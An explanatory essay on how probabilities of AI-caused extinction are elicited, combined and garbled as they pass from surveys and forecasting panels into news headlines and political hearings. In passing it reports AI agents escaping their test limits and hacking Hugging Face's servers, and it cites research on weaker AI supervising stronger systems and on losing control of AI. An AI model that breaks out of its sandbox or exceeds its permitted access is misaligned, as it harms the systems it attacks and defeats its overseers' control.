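Examples can pull people's answers too low as easily as a percentage scale can pull them too high, so the lower answer may not be the more considered one. The experiment does show that many of these people had no settled probability in mind before somebody asked.

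An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the question's format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed but pointed out that the effect could still be large. If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold, both groups would be far less affected than the public, but the published figures would still be almost worthless.

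Grace doubts that the AI Impacts results have this problem. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would type 5. She adds that she knows of only one case where the effect has been seen, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. Her point about rounding works for people who already have a number in mind. It is weaker for people who make one up on the spot, and quite a few of her respondents said they had hardly thought about the matter. Their median was the same as everyone else's, which eases the concern that the mix of participants skewed the result but does less to clarify what the 5% means.

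Until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, it is sensible to state the answer format along with the figure. Small figures need special care, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% may come more from the format than from respondents' beliefs about AI.

### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on particular threats. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. These are the headline figures, and a hurried reader could easily quote the 6% as the risk from AI.

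The medians for AI causing extinction by 2100 are lower. Grace and colleagues, comparing their own results with others, report that superforecasters gave 0.38%, experts on nuclear and biological risks 2%, experts on AI 3%, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally 4.75%. Because there were few AI experts, the 95% confidence interval for their 3% is wide, from 0.49% to 10%. That interval describes how precisely the tournament measured the group's median, not how unsure each expert was.

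A median also hides disagreement within a group. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero estimate of AI extinction risk, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. "Superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" presents their median as if they had agreed on it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did not bring the two sides together as the organisers had hoped. Neither side materially moved the other, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. That result counts against preferring the lower figure on the grounds that superforecasters have better records,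 although 38 short-range questions are weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

The expert group had its own selection problem. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other experts might have given a higher median, or a lower one if the least interested experts were also the least worried.

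The institute later ran a smaller exercise with 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics, a more than 160-fold difference. Because the organisers chose people for their opposing views, the gap shows only how far apart two informed groups can remain, not how divided experts are in general.

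A May 2026 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives 0.25 and 0.001 (25% and 0.1%) for what appears to be the same exercise. Rounding could explain the difference between 0.12% and 0.1%, but not the one between 20% and 25%. The most likely explanation is that the brief uses answers from an earlier stage, before the participants had finished their discussions. Anyone who quotes either pair should say which stage it comes from and keep the words "existential catastrophe" rather than shorten them to "extinction", which is narrower.

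### Conditional forecasts from the LEAP panel

The most recent large set of expert figures comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute surveys repeatedly. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the catastrophe in question is one that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The panel estimated its probability under different assumptions about how fast AI improves up to 2030. The median expert's answers were these:

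| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. The ratio is about five for a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, but more than twelve for one by 2030.

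The event definition matters here even more than the scenario. The same experts gave a median estimate of 62% for a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A newspaper could call either event a catastrophe, but the larger one involves a tenth of humanity, or around 800 million people. Researchers also use the word for smaller events. A recent study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see how others have answered. Its definition of "catastrophic" includes a loss of $100 billion, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with LEAP's.

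Now suppose that a campaigner writes, "Experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100." That drops the condition and, as with Maria Lind's estimate, the overall figure depends on how likely the condition is to hold. If there were only the two scenarios, and rapid progress had a probability of 25%, the calculation would be

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

The campaigner's figure would then be two and a half times too high. An opponent who quoted only the 2% would make the same mistake and give a figure that was too low. The real calculation needs a third term because LEAP also has a moderate scenario. The institute's summary gives no catastrophe figure for that scenario and no weight for any of the three.

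Even with all the weights, the result would be approximate, because medians don't combine in the way that one person's probabilities do. Take three experts who all put 25% on rapid progress and 75% on slow:

| Expert | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| B | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The medians for the two scenarios are the same as LEAP's, but the median overall risk is 3%, while the weighted average of the medians is 4%. Real experts also disagree about how likely rapid progress is, which could make the discrepancy larger. To find the median overall estimate, researchers have to ask each person for an overall estimate or calculate one from that person's answers.

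An earlier LEAP survey seems to offer the missing weights. It asked panelists to estimate what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. When the institute first published the results in late 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the panel had not estimated those chances.

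A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. An expert might put 20% on rapid progress and think that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, but that 20% would say "rapid" even if it didn't. That expert should expect 34% of the panel to say "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%). Reporting this share as a probability would overstate the expert's belief by 14 percentage points. Respondents also read the question in different ways. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having answered with a probability, so the published average probably mixes two kinds of answer.

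Two outside readers spotted the problem. One of them had earlier complained that the report left out the words "best matching", which made the 23% look like the chance that everything in the rapid scenario would come true. The institute accepted both points, and by December 2025 its report said that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

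The institute asked the question indirectly so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute also argued that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism had no large effect on the results, which is probably fair. But readers can't tell from the correction what each respondent had in mind, and a writer who wants to turn LEAP's 10% into an overall risk still has to choose a weight for rapid progress and tell the reader where it came from.

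## How one estimate changed in the press in September 2026

An estimate can lose its qualifiers within a day of publication. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the thread Jan Leike posted when he left OpenAI.

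### The original posts

Coxon gave no probability. He wrote that those developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", with the end of the decade as the deadline. His claim is about what other people think possible, and "could" covers anything from one chance in a thousand to near certainty. The end of the decade might mean December 2029 or December 2030, though most reporters who gave a year chose 2030.

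The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track.

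In a follow-up he wrote, "I think the risk from present models is low", and pointed out that Anthropic had said the same in its latest Risk Report. Fox Business quoted this second post in full in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He noted that Anthropic had already said this was happening faster than it expected.

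Hubinger's estimate has most of the parts of a complete one. The event is clear, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives Hubinger credit for that even though Lambert thinks estimating annihilation is useless. The estimate covers the ten years to September 2036, and the judgement is Hubinger's own. He stated no condition. He gave reasons to worry, but none for choosing 10% rather than 3% or 40%. He also didn't say how firm the figure was, and ">10%" is only a minimum.

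He also switched from "we" to "I", saying that "we" believe AI could kill everyone but giving the number as what "I personally" think.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon and wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", but gave no probability. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. Within days Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon's thread contains no number, so Amodei's agreement with him doesn't make Hubinger's estimate the company's.

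### Who said it, and what about

Three people from Anthropic had issued warnings, so the plural in The News International's headline, *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), is defensible, although the quoted words are Hubinger's alone. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported that "Anthropic researchers" had warned of superintelligent AI destroying humanity, "placing the odds in the double-digits". This plural is wrong because only one of them had given odds. The article quotes his post directly below, so an attentive reader can correct the mistake, but anyone who copies just the first sentence will repeat it.

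The petition site Care2 did the same in the title of a petition to leading senators, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which has gathered more than 29,000 signatures. The petition doesn't name a source for the figure, which appears to be Hubinger's. If it is his, the title attributes one person's estimate to several insiders and omits that 10% was his minimum.

Other writers confused Hubinger with Coxon, as Phoenix had. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, though the summary beneath it gets all three right. Leong's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, refers to Coxon's resignation but uses Hubinger's ten-year deadline. It also calls Coxon a safety researcher, which he was not; he trained models. Because the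 headline gives no probability, it also reads like a prediction.

*Shut It Down*, a South African report in Briefly News, called Hubinger a "former Anthropic employee" and argued that being a former insider gave his words weight. He still worked there, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. People judge a warning partly by what the speaker stands to gain or lose from it. A former employee can speak freely and no longer profits from the company's success, whereas a current employee may own part of the company and takes a risk by criticising it in public.

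The event also changed, and sometimes became milder. PBS reported that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. A threat to human life is much less severe than the death of everyone. PBS also replaced Coxon's "the people building AI" with "some". "Some" may well be closer to the truth, since Lambert, for one, isn't sure that a majority of lab employees share his views.

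The evidence in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) included Paul Christiano's statement that "most people could die", which falls short of extinction. The short item also left out two conditions that appeared in Axios, which printed more of what Christiano wrote. He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and thought most people could die if that happened.

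Comparing two figures can mislead even when both are right. Nolan noted that the median answer about losing control of AI in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 10%, and called this close to Hubinger's figure. But Hubinger put the probability of extinction alone, within ten years, at 10% or more, so he was considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent.

### From "within the next decade" to "by 2030"

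The most frequent error was in the deadline. Care2's petition begins by saying that Anthropic researchers have warned that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. That would be a tolerable paraphrase of Coxon, but the petition's title includes Hubinger's 10%, and readers will naturally combine that figure with the 2030 deadline.

A critic of the figure made the same mistake. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post word for word, including "within the next decade", but a few lines later calls the estimate "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". The petitioners wanted readers to take the number seriously and Shendruk wanted them to ignore it, so the error doesn't seem to come from a wish to alarm people.

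"Within the next decade" means the coming ten years, while "this decade" ends in about four, but the phrases are easy to confuse. Paddo's summary puts the chance of extinction at "over 10% this decade". The News International uses "within the decade" under its headline and "within the next decade" in its first paragraph. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although one of the three had given a ten-year horizon. The article later says that nobody is warning of an imminent threat.

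The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, lengthened the deadline instead. It puts those words in quotation marks as if Coxon had written them, but he wrote "by the end of the decade", which Williamson quotes correctly in the article. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits the deadline, and 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaces both the number and the decade with the vague "soon".

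How much difference does the shorter deadline make? Suppose the risk is the same every year. Then 10% over ten years implies a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. From Hubinger's post to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the probability of extinction by then would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%.

If the decade ends in December 2029, the figure would be about 3.4%. The error can also inflate the ten-year estimate. A reader who believed the petition's 10% by the end of 2030, and assumed the same yearly risk afterwards, would put the ten-year risk at about 22%, more than double the figure in Hubinger's post.

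But Hubinger did not claim that the risk was constant, and with AI that improves itself, most of the risk could fall within a short period. His probability for 2030 could be near zero if he expects that period to come later, or above 10% if he expects it sooner, since he gave only a minimum for the ten years. So 4.4% isn't his estimate for 2030 either, and his posts don't contain one.

### Present models, and fourteen versions compared

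The remark that current models pose a low risk was in a separate post, and many reports left it out. Without it, readers could easily think Hubinger was talking about the chatbots on their phones.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport quotes the first post without the second and concludes that by "AI" Hubinger probably meant the kind of unsupervised agent behind that summer's autonomous hacking incidents. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Newport argues that these agents can't become superintelligent on their own. That may be right, but Hubinger had said he was worried about superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, and he and Newport could agree that the agents of summer 2026 were not about to kill everyone.

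Several outlets kept the qualifiers. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes the number, the ten-year period and the attribution to one researcher in its headline, and the low risk from existing models in its text. Fox Business and NDTV quote both posts nearly in full. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also includes the ten-year period in its headline, and it reports Coxon's departure separately to avoid confusing the two men. Even good reports got the day of Coxon's post wrong. He posted on a Tuesday, but Fox Business gave the day as Sunday and Nolan's article gave it as Monday.

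*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) includes the low current risk, which few other versions did. But it omits "more than" before the 10% and adds that the figure applies "without proper safeguards", a condition found in neither of Hubinger's posts. This makes the figure sound like the risk in one avoidable future, when Hubinger had given it as his overall estimate.

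| Version | One person's view? | "More than" kept? | Horizon right? | Present models mentioned? | Basis stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business, report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NDTV, report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PinkNews, report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nolan, report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maxwell, headline and summary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
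| Briefly News, report | Yes, but "former" employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CBS News, headline | Yes | Yes | None given | No | No |
| The News International, headline and subheading | Plural, then one person | Yes | "Within the decade" | No | No |
| Shendruk, passage on the post | Yes | Yes | Right, then 2030 | No | Denies there is one |
| Axios, on averting doomsday | Plural, then one person | "Double-digits", then yes | Yes, in the quotation | No | No |
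| 650 KENI, headline | Yes | No figure | "Soon" | No | No |
| Chen, headline | Wrong person | No | 2030 | No | No |
| Care2, petition | "AI insiders" | No | 2030 | No | No |

No version gives a basis for the number because Hubinger's posts don't. Fox Business asked him, Coxon and both companies for comment, but its article includes no reply from any of them. A reporter without a reply can still tell readers that Hubinger didn't explain the figure. Briefly News instead called it "a precise probability", although it has no upper limit.

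### How people read the figure

Many people took the estimate as an alarm. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, describes how the story reached a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology, one of whom asked for her thoughts "on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". AI insiders had published similar numbers for years without causing this alarm. Harford wonders whether the difference was the timing, soon after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face's servers, or Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Congress was responding partly to this alarm. Taking the estimate as an alarm was not a misreading, because Hubinger was endorsing a resignation in protest and said that his company had no plan for the danger.

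Other critics saw the warnings as marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and these critics said that warnings of enormous power made the product look valuable and invited regulation that would protect the largest companies. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, could not make the same argument.

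In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Goedecke gives a better reply for both of them, pointing out that many AI researchers have believed and written this since the mid-2000s, when there was no share price to support. This is good evidence that the belief is sincere, but sincerity has no bearing on whether 10% is too high or too low, and a company can still benefit from a sincere warning.

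A third group objected to the number itself. Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by Hubinger's reputation rather than data. The mistake about 2030 doesn't affect that argument, since there are no past cases to count for 2036 either. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, reports the figure and the deadline correctly but complains that a percentage from Anthropic's alignment lead sounds like an expert estimate to most people, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold doesn't object to the warning but would prefer it without the number.

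Harford doubts that trading these figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulation, and cites a different forecast alongside Hubinger's. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Both figures include human extinction. The 2050 forecast covers a broader event than Hubinger's and allows 14 more years for it to happen, yet its probability is less than half of Hubinger's minimum. This disagreement would be hard to see if either forecast were quoted without its event or date.

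Axios's suggestion that people in labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty is the most charitable of the four readings. It would make ">10%" mean roughly "far too likely to ignore, and I can't say much more than that", which is consistent with Hubinger giving no basis for the figure and no upper limit. But Axios was describing how people in labs talk, and Hubinger didn't describe his own figure that way in either post. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether he meant it that way.

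### A headline and opening sentence that keep the content

PinkNews and Tom's Hardware show that a headline can include the person, the number and the deadline. Their one small flaw is that both describe a "chance" that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, the 10% might seem to be the probability that AI becomes dangerous enough to kill everyone, whether or not it ever does. The wording comes from Hubinger, who wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then that "it" was above 10%. He almost certainly meant the probability that AI will kill everyone, so "kills" would be clearer in the headlines.

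Fox Business used 15 words for its headline and 40 for its opening sentence. A version with all the qualifiers takes 13 and 39:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years, but he calls the risk from present models low. He does not say how he reached the 10% figure.

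## How estimates enter hearings, letters and bills

Lawmakers ask witnesses about estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, cite the estimates to support proposals, or appeal to the authority of the people who made them. Opponents of regulation attack the estimates or respond with very low ones. The number itself matters most when someone is questioning a witness. Letters and statements about bills often omit it, even when the politician is clearly responding to a warning that included one.

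### Questions put to witnesses

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" by asking the participants for their p(doom). Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reports that he asked each of the 17 to give both that figure and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence in thirty seconds or less. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), citing people in the room, reports that the answers varied widely and some participants declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but wouldn't give his own figure.

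The question specified almost nothing that a complete estimate needs. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability of AGI "being disastrous for humanity", which leaves open what counts as a disaster and by when. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, gave a figure somewhere in the double digits. He told Miller that he saw little use in an exact number, because a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all "unacceptably high". A threefold difference in the estimate would therefore not have changed his view that the risk was too high.

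Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat is "a decision problem" rather than a probability, because people are deciding what will happen, not predicting the weather. Whether or not that argument holds in general, it applies well to this meeting, because the senators were among the people who could change the outcome and Schumer didn't specify what to assume they would do.

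None of this appears in the official texts. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promises a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and doesn't mention p(doom). In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he draws four conclusions, including that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk, but gives no figure. The question is public knowledge only because participants talked to reporters.

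Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont convened a panel on 29 April 2026 that was livestreamed from the Capitol, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports. In his opening speech, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he quoted seven people and open letters on the danger of AI. Only one of the quotations contained a probability, Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out", and Sanders gave no date, horizon or condition for it. A few minutes later he asked the panel whether people like Hinton were exaggerating.

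Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, answered first. He said Hinton and others were "sugarcoating it". He thought the risk that "we basically end civilization as we know it" was probably "a lot higher than 20%" if AI development goes ahead without any regulation.

This sounds like a higher estimate of the same thing, but Tegmark had changed the event and added a condition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he puts the end of civilisation at 40% without regulation, thinks half of those cases would leave some people alive, and sees an even chance of regulation that removes the danger. His overall probability of extinction would then be

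0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%,

which is the bottom of Hinton's range.

Tegmark said he based his opinion on a paper his team had published at NeurIPS. He didn't name it, but it was probably *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how likely weaker AI systems are to succeed in supervising stronger ones. Getting from that estimate to a probability of catastrophe takes further assumptions. For those, Tegmark offered an analogy with the Washington zoo, where the smartest species is not the one in the cages. A listener could easily have thought that a leading conference had published a measurement of the risk of catastrophe.

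David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, put the risk above 50%, "if we don't do anything". He also mentioned Hinton's higher personal estimate, which most press reports leave out. He was less careful with surveys, saying they show that "most AI experts" give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents did so on the question about losing control of AI, and fewer than half did on the other three questions, so "about half" would have been accurate.

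No one on the panel was likely to call Hinton's figure exaggerated. Tegmark had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Krueger had initiated that year's joint statement on extinction risk. The other two, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, had joined Tegmark in a statement against building superintelligence. Neither Zeng nor Xue gave a number. Sanders summed up Tegmark's answer as "we have a lot to worry about", a summary that would fit an estimate of 5% equally well.

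Citizen Portal, a website that publishes AI-written summaries of government meetings, files the event under the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), although the event had no official status. One summary, *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026), calls it a hearing, refers to Sanders as "the Chair" and quotes Tegmark as an unnamed witness. Another, *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), says that committee members pressed the experts, though the questions came from Sanders. It also replaces Hinton's "wipe us out" with "catastrophic AI outcomes".

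Sanders convened the panel himself, so there is no committee testimony to cite. The best sources are Pekingnology's transcript and the automatic captions of the livestream, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, and the two agree on every figure. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) dates the panel to 30 April because the Chinese guests joined at seven that morning in Beijing, when it was still 29 April in Washington.

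### The Gladstone report

In early 2024, a few percentage estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe appeared in a report commissioned by the US State Department. The department had paid Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, $250,000 to report on the technology's security risks. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the authors spoke with more than 200 people. They recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models above a certain level of computing power and that a new agency license models below that level.

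Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, said that the report's authors had also privately asked experts at leading AI laboratories how likely they personally thought it was that an AI incident during 2024 could have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ran from 4% to 20%, and the report warned that they were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

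Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, found a later post on X in which Edouard Harris, a co-author, said that the team had asked only "5-10" people for the estimates behind the 4% to 20% range. Harris called the 20% "slightly more anomalous", but added that those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. With so few respondents, each end of the range may be one person's opinion, and leaving out a single person could have changed the range considerably. A reader who sees "more than 200 interviews" near "4% to 20%" will probably assume that many more people gave estimates.

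The event is also vague. "Global and irreversible effects" includes extinction, but it could also cover far milder outcomes, such as the release of an open-source model. Harris himself told TIME that the decision to release one is irreversible, and people anywhere in the world can download it.

Most surprisingly, the figures covered a single year. Krietzberg's article omits this, which makes them look like fairly ordinary p(doom) values when they were much more alarming. If the same risk applied every year, 4% a year would come to about 34% over a decade, and 20% a year to about 89%.

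The one-year deadline has also passed, which is rare for estimates of this kind. No global AI catastrophe happened in 2024, but this is only weak evidence about who was right. The person who gave 4% assigned this outcome a 96% probability, and the person who gave 20% assigned it 80%, so the result favours the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1 (0.96 ÷ 0.80).

The percentages don't seem to have been the basis for the recommendations. The public summary by Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, contains none, and states that "the timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain". It argues that the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible, so a plan should leave a wide margin of safety. Someone could accept that argument without settling on 4%, 20% or any other figure. The first page says that the views are the authors' own, not those of the State Department or the US government,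 so it would be wrong to call any of this a US government estimate.

Egan's article also attributes to Hinton an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within three decades, so the 30-year horizon was in print about nine months before the BBC interview of December 2024.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Basis | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgon, 2023 | Double digits | AGI is "disastrous for humanity" | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated | Sees little use in an exact number |
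| Laboratory staff, in the Gladstone report | 4–20% | "Global and irreversible effects" | The year 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Informal, probably biased |
| Hinton, as quoted by Sanders | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tegmark, April 2026 | "A lot higher than 20%" | The end of civilisation "as we know it" | Not stated | No regulation | A paper on supervising AI | "I think it's likely" |
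| Krueger, April 2026 | Above 50% | Extinction, going by the question | Not stated | Nobody acts | Surveys and expert warnings | Not stated |

### Appeals to insiders' authority

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% reached Congress within days in September 2026, but the politicians who responded mostly left out the number. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes the figure from Hubinger's post, but none of the politicians' remarks it quotes includes a percentage. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." On a television talk show, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker to call a special session.

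In the statement that Common Dreams quoted, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit that it "could threaten" humanity's future. He didn't use Hubinger's number, although he had used Hinton's twice in one evening in April. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the situation an emergency and asked for hearings and a ban on superintelligence.

Citing the warnings without a number is probably more effective. If Sanders had said "10%", an opponent could have asked where the number came from, and Hubinger's posts don't explain it. Without a number, an opponent has to argue that the builders are insincere or don't understand their own work. Leaving it out also let Sanders cite Jacob Coxon, who had given no probability. The drawback is that listeners don't learn how worried the insiders are.

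Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so Hubinger's estimate should not be treated as the premise for the ban. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. Casar cited the researchers' warnings the following week to support the existing proposal.

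Sanders had also made a case to the AI companies that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, so they can't answer it by disputing a probability. In an August 2026 letter, he accused them of betraying their own promises, which he quoted. For example, Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing an AI system that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce.

British politicians have also argued from events. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), starts with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. She asks whether the reporting rules are adequate and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. The letter contains no probabilities, since she could rely on an event that had already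 happened and that the minister could not dismiss as a guess.

The clearest example of a politician citing Hubinger is also British. Sky News reports that the MP Darren Jones wrote on 9 September to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. He cited Hubinger's comments, called for a new multinational treaty on AI and asked Burnham to put it on the agenda for the G7 and G20 meetings. Sky's report includes the ten-year horizon and Hubinger's remark that present models pose a low risk. But it doesn't quote Jones's letter, so it doesn't show whether he kept the words "more than", the horizon or the distinction between Hubinger and his employer.

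### Low and zero estimates

Some participants in the 2023 Senate forum gave a p(doom) of zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, because they worked for AI companies or invested in them. He may well be right, but this is one man's recollection of a closed meeting. Russell had signed the letter calling for a pause, and Miller doesn't name anyone who said zero. The opposite accusation also came up at the forum, that AI companies encourage alarm to win rules that keep out competitors. According to Miller's sources, those present quickly dismissed it.

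Taken literally, zero is a stranger answer than 90%, because nothing an AI system did could change the mind of someone who meant it. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's earlier odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Presumably the participants meant that the risk was too small to bother with. But 0.01% and 1% can both sound that small in conversation, and for an event that would kill eight billion people, 0.01% means 800,000 expected deaths and 1% means 80 million.

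Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expressed scepticism without giving a number. She told Miller that her p(doom) was about the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. She had developed the comparison in her written evidence to the forum, *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023), where she noted that people once feared the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth and that stopping the research for that reason would have been misguided.

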